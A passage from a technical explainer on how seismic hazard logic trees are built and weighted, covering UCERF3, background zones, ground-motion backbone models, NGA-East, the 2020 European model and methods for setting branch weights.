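If the cluster is continuing, the Poisson model has a weight of 0.75 and the renewal model 0.25. EPRI gave the renewal model the lower weight because steady loading is doubtful here and geologists understand the faults only moderately well. The central Poisson rate is about once in 420 years. With a moderate degree of regularity, the renewal model gives about once in 1,100 years, because only two centuries have passed since the last sequence. The team used a renewal model for only one other source, Charleston, where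 it gets a weight of 0.1 on one of three possible source shapes.

### California's 1,440 branches

The third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3) has a different problem. Geologists know many of the faults, but have to work out how fast each one slips and which ones can break together. UCERF3 treats this as one large calculation, solving for the rates of all the possible ruptures at once so that they fit the slip rates, the prehistoric earthquakes and the statewide total. Powers, Shome and Petersen (2017), in *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard*, describe its seven nodes with more than one branch:

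| Node | Branches and weights |
|---|---|
| Fault geometry | Two fault models, 0.5 each |
| Deformation (slip rates) | Geologic 0.3, Zeng 0.3, NeoKinema 0.3, average block model 0.1 |
| Magnitude for a given rupture size | Five relationships, 0.2 each |
| Slip along the rupture | Tapered 0.5, uniform 0.5 |
| Earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more a year | 6.5 (0.1), 7.9 (0.6), 9.6 (0.3) |
| Largest magnitude away from known faults | 7.3 (0.1), 7.6 (0.8), 7.9 (0.1) |
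| Smoothing of earthquakes away from known faults | Fixed 0.5, adaptive 0.5 |

The numbers of branches multiply to give 1,440 paths (2 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2). All of them treat earthquake timing as random in the long run, but a separate version of the forecast accounts for the time since each fault last ruptured.

At the deformation node, the experts dealt with conflicting evidence by weighting four models. Only about 170 of the 350 faults have direct geological data on slip. Satellite measurements can fill the gaps, but converting them to slip rates requires a model of how the crust moves. The geologic model matches the geological observations exactly. Of the other three, NeoKinema fits the satellite data best, and the Zeng model must stay within geological limits. The working group first gave NeoKinema and the block model weights of 0.2 each. After finding some alarmingly high slip rates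 in the block model, it moved half of that model's weight to NeoKinema. The total weights stayed at 0.6 for the geological models and 0.4 for the satellite-based ones.

Other branches have equal weights for different reasons. The group had no preference between the two fault models, which differ where the structure at depth is ambiguous. This kind of disagreement also matters at Diablo Canyon. For slip along a rupture, observations favour the tapered version, but in this model it creates too many small earthquakes at the ends of faults, so the group gave it no extra weight.

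Each path through the logic tree applies its choices to the whole state. On the Zeng branch, for example, every fault has the slip rate from the Zeng model, although the model might be right about one fault and wrong about another.

### When every branch is wrong in the same way

A logic tree with many paths can still leave out an important possibility. All 1,440 paths in UCERF3 use the same inversion method and the same adjustment to fault slip, because only one branch has any weight at each of those two nodes. In the eastern model, both master branches use the same earthquake catalogue, the same sources of repeated large earthquakes and the assumption that the locations of past earthquakes predict those of future ones, so switching between the branches does not test any of these.

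A missing fault is especially hard to notice. If an unknown fault in the earlier nine-path example also caused shaking above 0.3 g an average of 0.0005 times a year, the frequency on every path would be too low by 0.0005. The true mean would be 0.00128 instead of 0.00078, and the true median would be 0.0009 instead of 0.0004. The differences between the paths would stay the same, so the fault could not be detected from the spread of the results.

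The usual protection against this is a background zone, an area source that includes places where nobody has mapped a fault. UCERF3 uses a grid of cells a tenth of a degree across. The eastern model covers its whole region with zones, and every zone has at least one branch with a maximum magnitude of 7.9 or more. The studies of the 1980s sometimes allowed for the possibility that a zone could not produce earthquakes of magnitude 5 or above. EPRI reports a growing consensus that any part of such a region can produce them.

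The protection depends on the maximum magnitude and rate assigned to the zone. UCERF3's predecessor set the maximum for background earthquakes at magnitude 7. The 2010 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake reached 7.2 and did not occur strictly on a mapped fault. All three UCERF3 branches set the maximum above 7.2.

Rates are harder to correct because a background zone's rate of large earthquakes is estimated mainly from its small ones. A fault that stays quiet between large earthquakes therefore adds little to that estimate. The Cheraw fault is in an area with relatively few earthquakes, but it has its own source in the model because geologists found evidence of past ruptures. Any similar fault they have not found is represented only by the background rate.

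Background zones also understate the hazard near a real fault, because they spread its earthquakes over the whole zone. Suppose a zone of 100,000 square kilometres has one large earthquake every 5,000 years. If it were equally likely to start anywhere in the zone, one would start within 20 km of a given site about every 400,000 years. If all of these earthquakes come from a single fault within 20 km of the site, the local rate is 80 times higher. The zone's total rate is correct, but the hazard is slightly too high at most sites and much too low at the few near the fault. NRC guidance therefore requires anyone using the regional model to license a nuclear plant to also collect local data and add any important source the data reveal.

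## Choosing branches for ground motion

The aleatory scatter in ground motion stays inside the hazard integral, so the ground-motion branches mostly concern the median, which is how hard the ground typically shakes in, say, a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 km away. In many places nobody has recorded such an earthquake. *Methods for assessing the epistemic uncertainty captured in ground-motion models* (Aldama-Bustos, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the project team for Sizewell C, a new nuclear plant in England, had regional records only from earthquakes that were generally below magnitude 5.3 and more than 100 km from the instruments.

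The older approach is to fill the branches with several published models and weight them. The main alternative is to scale one model, the backbone, up and down by stated amounts.

### Published models on the branches

The 2013 European hazard model used published ground-motion models, and *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe*, by Delavaud, Cotton and colleagues, describes how the team chose them. Six experts weighted a pre-selected list of models, while a separate test scored the models against recorded shaking. The team used both results to pick the smallest set that would capture the uncertainty. It chose four models for active regions with shallow earthquakes, each from a different part of the world, and two for the old, stable crust around the Baltic, both from eastern North America. The choice of models affected the hazard more than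 their weights did.

Choosing branches from published models gives more models to regions with more data, because the number available depends on how many teams had enough data, and enough reason, to publish one. But uncertainty should be greatest in the regions with the least data. Weatherill and Cotton (2020), in *A ground motion logic tree for seismic hazard analysis*, give the example of the Baltic, where strong shaking is poorly known but a short list of models with similar assumptions inevitably has a narrow spread.

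Musson proposed that a model's weight should be the probability that it is the best one available. According to Douglas's *Capturing geographically-varying uncertainty in earthquake ground motion models*, Bommer objected that a lone model would then get a weight of one. The tree would show no epistemic uncertainty, even though the region might have only one model because it has so few records.

Adding more models does not solve the problem if they are near-copies. Five teams developed ground-motion models for the western United States from a common database while discussing their work with each other. The USGS considered the models too similar for its 2014 national hazard model, so it added a higher and a lower branch around each model.

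### When the models happen to agree

Suppose three published models predict median peak accelerations of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 g for the same earthquake. With equal weights, the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is about 0.04, so the predictions typically differ from their average by about 4%. This measures how similar the three equations are at one magnitude and distance, but not how well the shaking is known. The predictions may be close because the three teams fitted much the same records, or because their curves happen to cross at that distance.

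Engineers call this narrowing "pinching". In *Modelling seismic ground motion and its uncertainty in different tectonic contexts*, their later account of the European model, Weatherill, Kotha and colleagues (2024) say that models fitted to overlapping data tend to converge in the middle of the data set. Some convergence is reasonable there because that is where records are most plentiful. But for a site in England, records from California cannot show whether English earthquakes shake the ground in the same way.

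Pinching lowers the mean hazard as well as the spread. Over a limited range, a hazard curve is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the annual frequency of exceedance is proportional to a^(−k), where a is the level of shaking and k is the steepness of the curve. Raising every median by a factor F multiplies the frequency by F^k. If ln F is normal with standard deviation σμ, averaging over it gives:

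mean frequency at a fixed level = median frequency × exp(k²σμ²/2)

shaking at a fixed mean frequency = median shaking × exp(kσμ²/2)

Douglas uses the second formula, which he takes from Toro (2006). With k = 2, the shaking rises by less than 0.2% when σμ is 0.04, by 9% when it is 0.3, and by 43% when it is 0.6.

Douglas also runs the formula backwards to estimate σμ from published hazard results. For Mühleberg, a Swiss nuclear site, the 2013 European model gives 0.18 and PEGASOS gives 0.41. The European model gives 0.13 for Istanbul and 0.23 for Edinburgh, while a dedicated study of Thyspunt, a nuclear site in South Africa, gives 0.51. These estimates are rough because he attributes all the uncertainty in the hazard to ground motion. Douglas concludes that the regional trees are too narrow, especially in stable areas, although he says the site studies may be too wide. Either way, two estimates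 of σμ for the same Swiss site should not differ by a factor of two.

### Scaling one model

A backbone model makes the analysts choose the spread directly. Suppose they choose an epistemic standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms. With the three-branch Gaussian rule, the outer branches are √3 × 0.3 = 0.52 above and below the centre, which means multiplying the median by 1.68 and 0.60. If the backbone predicts 0.21 g and the hazard curve has k = 2, the branches are:

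| Branch | Weight | Multiplier | Median shaking | Frequency of exceeding a fixed level, relative to the middle branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1/6 | 0.60 | 0.12 g | 0.35 |
| Middle | 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.21 g | 1.00 |
| Upper | 1/6 | 1.68 | 0.35 g | 2.83 |

The mean frequency is 20% higher than the middle branch's, and the upper branch contributes 39% of the mean. With the three published models above, the mean would be 0.3% higher than the middle branch's.

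In 2014, Atkinson, Bommer and Abrahamson argued for starting with a model that fits well and adjusting it for the physical properties that analysts are unsure about. These include stress drop, which affects how strongly an earthquake of a given size shakes the ground at high frequencies, as well as how quickly the waves lose energy in the rock and how the ground at the site responds. *Innovations in Ground Motion Characterisation for the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model* (Weatherill, Kotha and colleagues, 2020) draws on their argument that screening published models against local data often leaves only one that fits, or none. The regions with the least information then get the fewest models and the smallest range of predictions.

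This seems the better question, since a seismologist can look for evidence about stress drop in the Baltic but not about how many papers should have been written. Douglas's *Calibrating the backbone approach* adds that the weights have a clearer meaning because the branches are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. The branches are mutually exclusive, since average shaking in a region cannot be both 0.60 and 1.68 times the backbone's prediction. They are exhaustive only in a looser sense, because they stand in for a continuous range, and that range includes only the errors the analysts thought to scale for.

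The size of the multipliers is the hard part. When the USGS widened its five western models, it used:

multiplier = exp[0.4 √(n/N)]

Here N is the number of earthquakes behind the model at the magnitude and distance in question, and n is the number at magnitude 7 or more within 10 km, where there are usually the fewest. The multiplier is about 1.5 for that group and 1.1 where there are 16 times as many earthquakes. Douglas thinks the square root is reasonable, since the error in an average shrinks the same way, but finds the 0.4 arbitrary. A model with one earthquake in the magnitude 7 group would get the same multiplier there as a model with hundreds.

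### Where the standard deviation comes from

Differences between well-recorded regions can justify the number. Suppose five such regions have median shaking of 0.67, 0.82, 1.00, 1.22 and 1.49 times the backbone's prediction for the same magnitudes and distances. The natural logarithms of these multipliers have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If a sixth region has no records, and nobody has a reason to think it unusual, its multiplier could plausibly come from the same distribution.

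Douglas proposes a version of this for Europe. He compares regions at distances of about 20 to 60 km, where models have the most data and energy loss along the path has little effect. Most of the remaining difference between regions should then come from stress drop.

He treats this regional uncertainty separately from statistical uncertainty, which exists even in a well-recorded region because the number of records is finite. The statistical part is about 0.1 for good models in the middle of their range, and approaches 0.3 for poorly constrained models at the edges. Sparse data can cause large errors, as in an Italian model from 1987 that was based on 95 recordings from 17 earthquakes. When Bindi and colleagues refitted the same equation in 2009 with 235 recordings from 27 earthquakes, they found that the old version was less than 5% too high for magnitude 4.5 at short distances, but more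 than 50% too high for magnitude 7 at around 100 km.

The regional spread should shrink as local records arrive. Suppose it starts at 0.3, and individual earthquakes in a region vary around the regional average by 0.4. Ten well-recorded earthquakes fix that average to within 0.4/√10 = 0.13. Combining this with the starting spread gives:

1/√(1/0.3² + 1/0.13²) ≈ 0.12

The outer multipliers then narrow from 0.60 and 1.68 to about 0.82 and 1.22, centred on the local earthquake data. Douglas and colleagues built a similar scheme for earthquakes caused by geothermal projects and other human activity. It starts with 36 models spanning the plausible physical properties and reweights them once a site has records. The scheme worked on data from the Cooper Basin in Australia that had not been used to build the models.

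The weak point is the assumption that the new region belongs to the same statistical population as the recorded ones. Europe's records of strong shaking come mostly from the Mediterranean, and Weatherill and Cotton accept that there is little data to test whether northern Europe is similar.

### What a single multiplier leaves out

Models also differ in how quickly shaking grows with magnitude and fades with distance, and a constant multiplier cannot represent these differences. Suppose two models both predict 0.10 g at 30 km from an earthquake, but one predicts 0.02 g at 100 km and the other 0.04 g. Turning the first model into the second would require a multiplier of 1 at 30 km and 2 at 100 km. This difference could be crucial for a site whose main threat is a large, distant source such as New Madrid.

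Aldama-Bustos and colleagues found this problem in real backbones. In the European backbone, the epistemic uncertainty was the same at every magnitude. In a UK backbone they built for comparison, it barely changed with distance at most of the periods they examined. They suggest that this is unrealistic, because the uncertainty in physics-based models varies with both magnitude and distance, and that it could overstate the uncertainty where there are plenty of good records. They limit this criticism to these particular backbones, which is fair, since analysts can use more than one adjustment.

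For example, the European model has a separate node for attenuation, the loss of energy as waves travel through rock. The term in the equation is:

c₃ × [√(R² + h²) − √(30² + h²)] / 100

R is the distance in kilometres, h is a number that depends on the earthquake's depth, and c₃ sets the rate of loss. The term is zero at 30 km and grows beyond that. Two branches whose values of c₃ differ by 0.5 would agree at 30 km and differ by a factor of about 1.6 at 130 km. Because this node alone would give no spread at 30 km, the tree also needs the node for the strength of the source, which separates the branches at every distance.

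### NGA-East: filling the gaps between models

NGA-East, a SSHAC Level 3 study, developed ground-motion models for central and eastern North America. Its team started with published and newly commissioned models but did not put them on the branches. *The NGA-East Ground Motion Characterization (GMC) Model*, by Goulet, Al Atik and colleagues, explains that a collection of existing models may be redundant in some places and have gaps in others. The team's method has five steps.

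Ten groups developed new models for the project. The team also reviewed ten older models and rejected them all, eight because newer work had superseded them and two because they were out of date, fitted poorly below magnitude 5 and did not cover some periods of shaking. It then extended the chosen seed models to distances under 10 km and up to 1,500 km. Weatherill and colleagues count 20 seed models, while the project's own example for a magnitude 6 earthquake 200 km away uses 18 values.

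The team turned the seed models into a continuous distribution. It calculated how much their predictions vary at each magnitude and distance, and how predictions for different magnitudes and distances are correlated. A model that is high for magnitude 6 is likely to be high for magnitude 6.5 too. The team then adjusted the variance to a target that was lowest where there were data, increased beyond the data, and was larger than in the western United States. It generated many new models with this variance and these correlations, and discarded any that broke rules about what is physically plausible.

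**Draw a map of the models.** Each model is a long list of predictions, one for each combination of magnitude and distance, so comparing thousands of models directly is difficult. A Sammon's map, which John Sammon introduced in 1969, shows each model as a point on a flat page. It places the points so that the distances between them match the differences between the lists as closely as possible, by minimising:

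E = (1/Σ Dᵢⱼ) × Σ (Dᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Dᵢⱼ

Dᵢⱼ is the difference between models i and j over all their predictions, dᵢⱼ is the distance between their points on the page, and both sums run over every pair of models. Dividing by Dᵢⱼ gives more weight to preserving small differences than large ones. A point's position is meaningful only relative to the other points. On one such map, Douglas plots three published models, along with copies of each with its predictions doubled or halved to imitate a simple backbone.

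To pick representative models, the team drew an ellipse on the map and divided it into 17 cells, with boundaries at 10%, 75% and 95% of the distribution for the center, body and range (the SSHAC terms for the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its limits). It then computed one model for each cell. A cluster of nearly identical models therefore cannot dominate the branches, and a cell can have a model even if nobody had published one like it.

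A cell's weight depends mainly on its share of the generated models. At frequencies from 1 to 10 Hz, this share counts for 80% of the weight, and two measures of how well the cell's predictions fit recorded shaking count for 10% each. For example, a cell with 6% of the generated models, and weights of 9% and 12% on the two measures of fit, would get 0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 12 = 6.9%. At other frequencies, only the share of generated models counts.

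Goulet, Bozorgnia and colleagues (2021), in *NGA-East Ground-Motion Characterization model part I*, confirm the final total of 17 median models, which apply to magnitudes from 4.0 to 8.2 and distances up to 1,500 km. They say that the process is repeatable and relies less on expert opinion than earlier ones. It is easier to repeat, but much of the judgment has moved to choosing the target variance, which sets how far apart the 17 models are. The recorded data have little effect on the weights, which is understandable in a region with so few large recorded earthquakes, but it means that the later steps would mostly leave a poor choice of target uncorrected.

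Douglas finds the method scientifically appealing but too demanding for projects without considerable resources. The USGS had those resources, and the *2018 update of the US National Seismic Hazard Model* includes 31 new models for the central and eastern states, among them the NGA-East models. The NRC's *Seismic Hazard Report Background* also uses NGA-East at nuclear sites, in place of a 2013 EPRI model.

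### The European tree of 2020

The 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model replaced the list of published models used in 2013 with a regional backbone. By then Europe had a much larger database of strong-shaking recordings. For shallow earthquakes, Weatherill and colleagues describe a backbone fitted to 16,344 recordings of 786 earthquakes from 1,357 stations. Its equation includes two terms that vary by region, one for how energetic the earthquakes are and one for how quickly shaking weakens with distance.

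The team used each term's standard deviation across the regions to set three branches for that term with the Gaussian rule. This gives nine paths, with weights from 0.44 in the middle to 0.03 at the corners. An earlier proposal by Douglas had a third node for statistical uncertainty and 27 paths. The European team dropped that node because the differences between regions already include some statistical error, which a separate node would have counted twice. Instead, it used the larger of the regional and statistical values for the source node.

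The full regional spread applies by default where the database has too few records to narrow it. In 2013, the team added models from eastern North America to those from active regions because stable crust might have stronger earthquakes or slower attenuation. The default branches now account for this possibility in most of northern and western Europe.

The team had enough records to estimate attenuation for 45 of 111 regions, which it grouped into five clusters. Shaking fades faster than average in much of the Apennines and western Italy, perhaps because of hot, highly strained crust and active volcanoes. It fades more slowly than average in the Pyrenees and central and eastern Europe. Each cluster has its own attenuation branches, whose centre and spread come from that cluster's data. The team could also estimate the source term for 54 of 119 zones, but most had few earthquakes and the pattern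 was difficult to explain, so it kept the full source spread everywhere.

This scheme did not fit the part of Europe northeast of a line from Denmark to the Black Sea, where the crust is thicker, older and cooler, and the database has no strong-shaking records. Weatherill and Cotton judged the area to be more like eastern North America. They fitted a single equation to the predictions of the NGA-East seed models and used the variation between those models to set the branches. The resulting hazard was comparable to that from the tree used in the eastern United States, even though the two teams had built their branches differently. This is reassuring about the method, but it does not show that Baltic earthquakes behave like those in eastern North America, because both trees depend on the same seed models. Weatherill and Cotton acknowledge this, and their final tree allows for the possibility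 that Baltic earthquakes behave differently.

The team had some records of earthquakes in subduction zones, where one plate slides under another, but not enough to build a new model. They adjusted the attenuation of a published model to Mediterranean data and set the outer attenuation branches wide enough to roughly include the range in other subduction models worldwide. Published models therefore still determine part of the spread, even though they are not branches.

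The whole tree has nine branches in each of ten regions. After the first hazard calculations, experts from France, Portugal and Iceland pointed to extra data, and the team adjusted the branches or boundaries there without changing the rest. If the team had used a list of published models, it would have had to find other models for those countries or change the weights.

### The best case for published models

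Some studies still use published models instead of a backbone. The Sizewell C team reduced eleven candidate models to five, only one of which used UK data. It then made 15 branches by adjusting each model for the rock at the site with three values of kappa, a measure of how much high-frequency shaking the rock near the surface removes.

The team then checked the tree for the faults that critics expect. On a Sammon's map, the 15 branches covered the area spanned by all the candidates, with no clusters. Plots of the percentiles showed some pinching, but not enough to reject the tree. The team set a minimum σμ of 0.2, based on the well-recorded western United States. The tree fell below this near magnitude 4.5 at 8 km for periods around half a second, and within 10 km for periods above one second. Neither shortfall had much effect on the results, because a range of magnitudes and distances contributes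 to the hazard at Sizewell. The σμ implied by the final hazard curves stayed above 0.2 at every period.

As another check, the team built the UK backbone, with three values of stress drop and three of kappa. Its 16th, 50th and 84th percentiles were generally close to those of the 15 branches, with differences mainly at distances around 100 km. Some of this agreement comes from shared models, which weakens the check. The backbone scaled a Californian-type model by Chiou and Youngs, using UK properties from a model by Rietbrock and Edwards, and both models were already among the five on the tree.

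Aldama-Bustos and colleagues also found pinching, or low uncertainty at intermediate periods, in several of the other trees they examined, including ones for Wylfa in Wales and Thyspunt. They suggest that the low uncertainty could be real, either because there are more good records at those periods or because stress drop and similar properties matter less there. If so, a backbone with a constant multiplier would be too wide. But many of the trees use models that share data, so they could all be too narrow for the same reason.

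Douglas tested how a logic tree built in 1981 would have performed in California, giving equal weights to three models that analysts would probably have chosen at the time. He compared its predictions with recordings from 1981 to 2011, divided into 100 combinations of magnitude and distance. The upper branch was about right and the lower one was somewhat too low, so the tree included about the right amount of uncertainty, or slightly too much. He suggests that seismologists may not need more sophisticated models or trees.

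The result is encouraging, but it covers only peak acceleration, and combining the recordings assumes that shaking does not differ between regions. Choosing the three models 35 years later also leaves some room for hindsight. Most importantly, nobody can repeat the test where there are few records, which is where the case against published models is strongest.

Weatherill and colleagues note that the two approaches can also be combined. The Thyspunt study scaled each of three published models, with four branches for stress drop: one below the original value, one at it and two above. Using three models preserves differences in how shaking changes with magnitude and distance, while the scaling covers the possibility that all three predict too much or too little shaking for South Africa. This seems better than either approach alone when good models are available. The three models still need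 to be checked for overlap, since scaling near-copies would add little beyond scaling one of them.

### From regions to single sites

A regional model still treats differences between sites within a region as scatter. If one site always shakes harder than another because of the rock beneath it, the model counts the difference as part of the aleatory variability at both. Seismologists call this the ergodic assumption, which uses variation between many places to represent variation between earthquakes at one place. NGA-East provides one standard deviation for ergodic calculations and another, for a single station, that leaves out the differences between sites.

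Suppose the scatter has three independent parts, with standard deviations of 0.40 between earthquakes, 0.40 between sites and 0.45 for everything else. Their squares add, so the total standard deviation is 0.72, and the chance that an earthquake produces more than three times the median shaking is 6.4%. If records show that a site is exactly average, the between-site part drops out, the total falls to 0.60 and the chance to 3.4%. If they show that the site shakes 1.5 times as hard as average, the chance is about 12%.

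Without such records, the analysts have learned nothing about the site, so they have to put the difference on the branches. Three branches with a standard deviation of 0.40 give an average chance of 6.5%, close to the original figure, but the spread between the curves now shows how much the analysts could learn by installing instruments. An analyst who used the smaller scatter and left out the branches would make the site look safer without any evidence.

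The same reasoning applies to paths. Waves from one fault to one site cross the same rock each time, so part of the difference between the model and the recordings should repeat from one earthquake to the next. The European model partly accounts for this with its attenuation clusters, but at the scale of regions. Estimating these differences for single sites and paths requires repeated recordings. More than 900 of the European stations have more than three recordings, and some have over 30, but a new nuclear site may have none.

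## Setting the branch weights

A team with a list of candidate models must decide which to keep and how much weight to give each. In most nuclear studies, experts settle this by argument. Other methods include weighting the models equally, scoring them against recorded earthquakes, comparing a few at a time in a structured way, and testing the experts.

### What to leave out

The NRC rules out keeping indefensible models at a low weight because doing so defeats the purpose of evaluating the evidence, adds needless computation and can unintentionally change the calculated hazard.

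In the nine-path example, the average chance that an earthquake would produce shaking above 0.3 g was 3.4%. Suppose someone proposes a model that puts the chance at 50%, and the team gives it a weight of 0.02 out of courtesy, although nobody on the team believes it. After the other weights are scaled down to make room, the mean hazard rises from 0.00078 to 0.00100, and almost a quarter of the new mean comes from the added model.

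The NRC expects a documented technical reason for leaving a model out, as it does for a weight. The SHARE project, which produced the 2013 European hazard model, used published exclusion rules. Delavaud and colleagues started with more than 250 ground-motion models and removed those that came from an irrelevant type of region, lacked peer review, had poor documentation or had newer replacements, among other faults. This left 19 models for active regions, eight for subduction zones and six for stable regions. None of the rules was based on the strength of the predicted shaking, so it would have been hard to use them to drop a model because its predictions were inconvenient.

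The NRC also warns that distributions tend to be too narrow. People underestimate their uncertainty and stay too close to the first number they see, and published models may not cover the full range of possibilities. Removing a bad model can narrow the distribution further. If the team drops the model that predicts the strongest shaking because its method is wrong, it still has to consider whether the shaking could be that strong for some other reason.

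### Weights from argument

After hearing the proponents of rival models at a workshop, a Level 3 team sets preliminary weights in closed meetings of three to five days each. An analyst runs the hazard calculation to show which choices matter. At another workshop, the team answers questions about its reasons from a participatory peer review panel (PPRP), independent reviewers who follow the study from the start. The team then revises the weights, and every member must endorse the final version.

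A SSHAC study aims to represent the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, but the NRC says that no quantitative test can prove that the result does so. The study is needed because no such test exists. Reviewers can check that the team considered the evidence and gave reasons for its weights, but those reasons rarely lead to an exact number. For example, EPRI's eastern model used 0.6 for a slightly preferred branch and 0.8 for one with stronger support, but it would be hard to show that 0.6 was a better choice than 0.65.

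Experts can also become attached to an early answer, which psychologists call anchoring. The NRC suggests dividing early hazard results by those of a base case, so that the team can see which choices matter without learning how hazardous the site looks. It also advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because people who have worked hard to document a model are reluctant to change it.

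According to the NRC, studies have found that the most effective way to counter such biases is to make experts aware of them. This seems optimistic, because the NRC also describes the biases as inherent in all expert judgment. Hiding the absolute hazard from the experts is probably safer, because it works even if they forget the warning.

### Equal weights depend on how you divide the question

Equal weights seem neutral, and experts often use them when they have little information. The SHARE experts gave equal weights to models they did not know well. In a Level 4 study, the most demanding kind, each expert builds a separate tree, and a facilitator generally combines the trees with equal weights.

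But the result of equal weighting depends on whether analysts count individual models or groups of models. For most of Europe's stable crust, the SHARE team used three models from active regions and two from eastern North America, because it was unsure which kind of region the shaking would resemble, and gave each model a weight of 0.2. The active-region models therefore got 0.6 in total and the North American ones 0.4, a split that may be reasonable but comes from the number of models in each group. Equal weights on the two groups would have given each active-region model about 0.17 and each North American one 0.25.

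People make a similar mistake when they choose weights by intuition. *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA* (Runge and Scherbaum, 2012) explains that people tend to start with equal weights for all branches and then adjust them according to their beliefs. If they adjust too little, splitting a branch into several raises its total weight. This is called partition dependence, or pruning bias.

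Suppose a geologist believes there is a 40% chance that a fault is active, but sets the branch weights halfway between equal weights and that belief. With two branches, "active" and "inactive", the active branch starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.45. If the geologist then splits the active branch into three possible magnitudes, the tree has four branches, so the active ones start with a total of 0.75 and end with 0.575. The weights now make the fault more likely than not to be active, although the geologist has learned nothing new about it.

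Asking first whether the fault is active, and about magnitude only if it is, avoids this problem. The problem is harder to avoid at a node with a dozen ground-motion models and no natural way to group them.

Grading the models does not solve this problem either. Suppose a team scores three models for quality on a ten-point scale, gives them 8, 7 and 6, and divides each score by the total. The weights are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, which are close to equal. Raising the last score from 6 to 7 changes each weight by less than 0.04, so the hazard estimate will hardly change. Runge and Scherbaum warn that this can wrongly suggest that the estimate is robust.

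### Comparing a few models at a time

An earlier proposal, by Runge, Scherbaum and Riggelsen in *Quantification of Expert Knowledge for PSHA Using Graphical Tools*, uses bets to set the weights. The expert imagines that the model that should be used will be revealed tomorrow, and chooses between betting on a particular model and betting on drawing a winning ball from an urn. If the expert prefers the model when 20% of the balls win but the urn when 30% do, the model's weight is between 0.2 and 0.3. A second urn shows the total weight given so far, which helps the expert make the weights sum to one.

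This bet could never be settled, because nobody will learn which model is right. But to consider it, the expert still has to compare the weight with a known probability, which scoring a model out of ten does not require.

In the 2012 method, an expert gives relative weights to the models in one small subset at a time. The computer chooses each subset to get the most information from the answer, then finds the weights that best fit all the answers. This takes much less work than comparing every pair of models, which would require 91 questions for 14 models.

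The answers will usually conflict to some extent. Suppose an expert says that model A deserves twice the weight of B, B twice the weight of C, and A three times the weight of C. The first two answers imply that A should have four times the weight of C. A simple way to reconcile them is to choose the weights whose ratios are closest to the answers on a logarithmic scale:

| Comparison | Expert's answer | Ratio after fitting |
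|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 1.8 |
| B to C | 2 | 1.8 |
| A to C | 3 | 3.3 |

The weights are then 0.54 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.16 for C. Runge and Scherbaum also use the amount of conflict to measure how much confidence to place in the weights. This useful information is missing when an expert simply writes down weights that sum to one. But an expert who has misunderstood the evidence may still give perfectly consistent, wrong answers.

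### Scoring models against recorded earthquakes

If there are enough recordings, analysts can test how well each model predicts them. The SHARE team used a score called the average log-likelihood, which Scherbaum and others had proposed for ground-motion models in 2009:

LLH = −(1/N) Σ log₂ g(xᵢ)

N is the number of recordings, xᵢ is one recorded value, and g(xᵢ) is the model's probability density at that value. A lower score is better. The score depends on the model's scatter as well as its median, so a model scores worse if recordings often fall far outside the range it predicts as likely.

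Base-2 logarithms give the score in bits. If one model's score is one bit higher than another's, the geometric mean of the densities it assigned to the recordings is half as large. To turn scores into weights, the team calculated 2^(−LLH) for each model and divided by the total. Scores of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 give weights of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

A badly biased model can keep a large weight under this scheme. Suppose model A has the right median and the right scatter, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural logarithms. Model B has the same scatter, but its median is twice A's for every earthquake. B's score will be about 0.7 bits worse, and the weights will be 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B. The weights will stay at these values even after thousands of recordings have made B's error clear.

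### Why not use Bayes' rule?

Bayes' rule would reject B quickly. If the models start with equal weights and the recordings are independent, the updated weights are proportional to the probability density of the whole set of recordings:

weight ∝ 2^(−N × LLH)

This formula differs from the SHARE formula only in including N. The SHARE formula in effect treats the whole data set as a single average recording. The table shows the weights for scores of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 as the number of independent recordings grows.

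| Independent recordings | Score 1.5 | Score 2.0 | Score 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻³⁰ |

With 100 recordings, a difference of half a bit per recording gives odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a million billion to one, which leaves the other two models with almost no weight.

SHARE's data show why such odds are not credible. The team tested 14 models for active regions on 1,533 European recordings. An Italian model came first with a score of 2.378, and a model by Cauzzi and Faccioli came second with 2.396. If the recordings were independent, this small difference would give odds of roughly 200 million to one in favour of the Italian model. On 1,755 recordings from outside Europe, a third model came first and the Italian one came seventh. Bayes' rule would have given nearly all the weight to a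 different model in each test.

Part of the problem is that the recordings are not independent. An unusually energetic earthquake tends to produce stronger shaking than expected at every station that records it, so a hundred recordings of one earthquake provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. Allowing for this would weaken the odds, but an advantage of half a bit per recording still gives odds of 32 to 1 after only ten independent recordings.

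More seriously, this use of Bayes' rule assumes that one of the models is right. Musson (2012) says in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment* that models are never true, though some are better than others. Suppose three models predict shaking that is 30%, 40% and 50% too strong. With enough data, nearly all the weight goes to the first, and the tree shows almost no uncertainty around an answer that is 30% too high.

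The recordings may also come from earthquakes smaller than the ones that matter most to a nuclear site. A model that accurately predicts shaking from moderate earthquakes may do badly for large ones. SHARE's European data had few large earthquakes, so the team needed the second data set.

When a team keeps several models after testing them on hundreds of recordings, it therefore makes more sense to treat them as a rough sample of how hard the ground might shake. The team cannot consistently treat them as complete rival theories, one of which is exactly right. *On the predictive information criteria for model determination in seismic hazard analysis* (Varini and Rotondi, 2016) distinguishes choosing a model for explanation from choosing one for prediction. The purpose of a hazard study is prediction, and a mixture of imperfect models may predict better than any one of them.

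Bayes' rule works better when the branches cover a continuous range. In the earlier backbone example, ten well-recorded earthquakes reduced the regional standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.12. That calculation counted earthquakes instead of recordings, and it did not require one of a few published equations to be exactly right.

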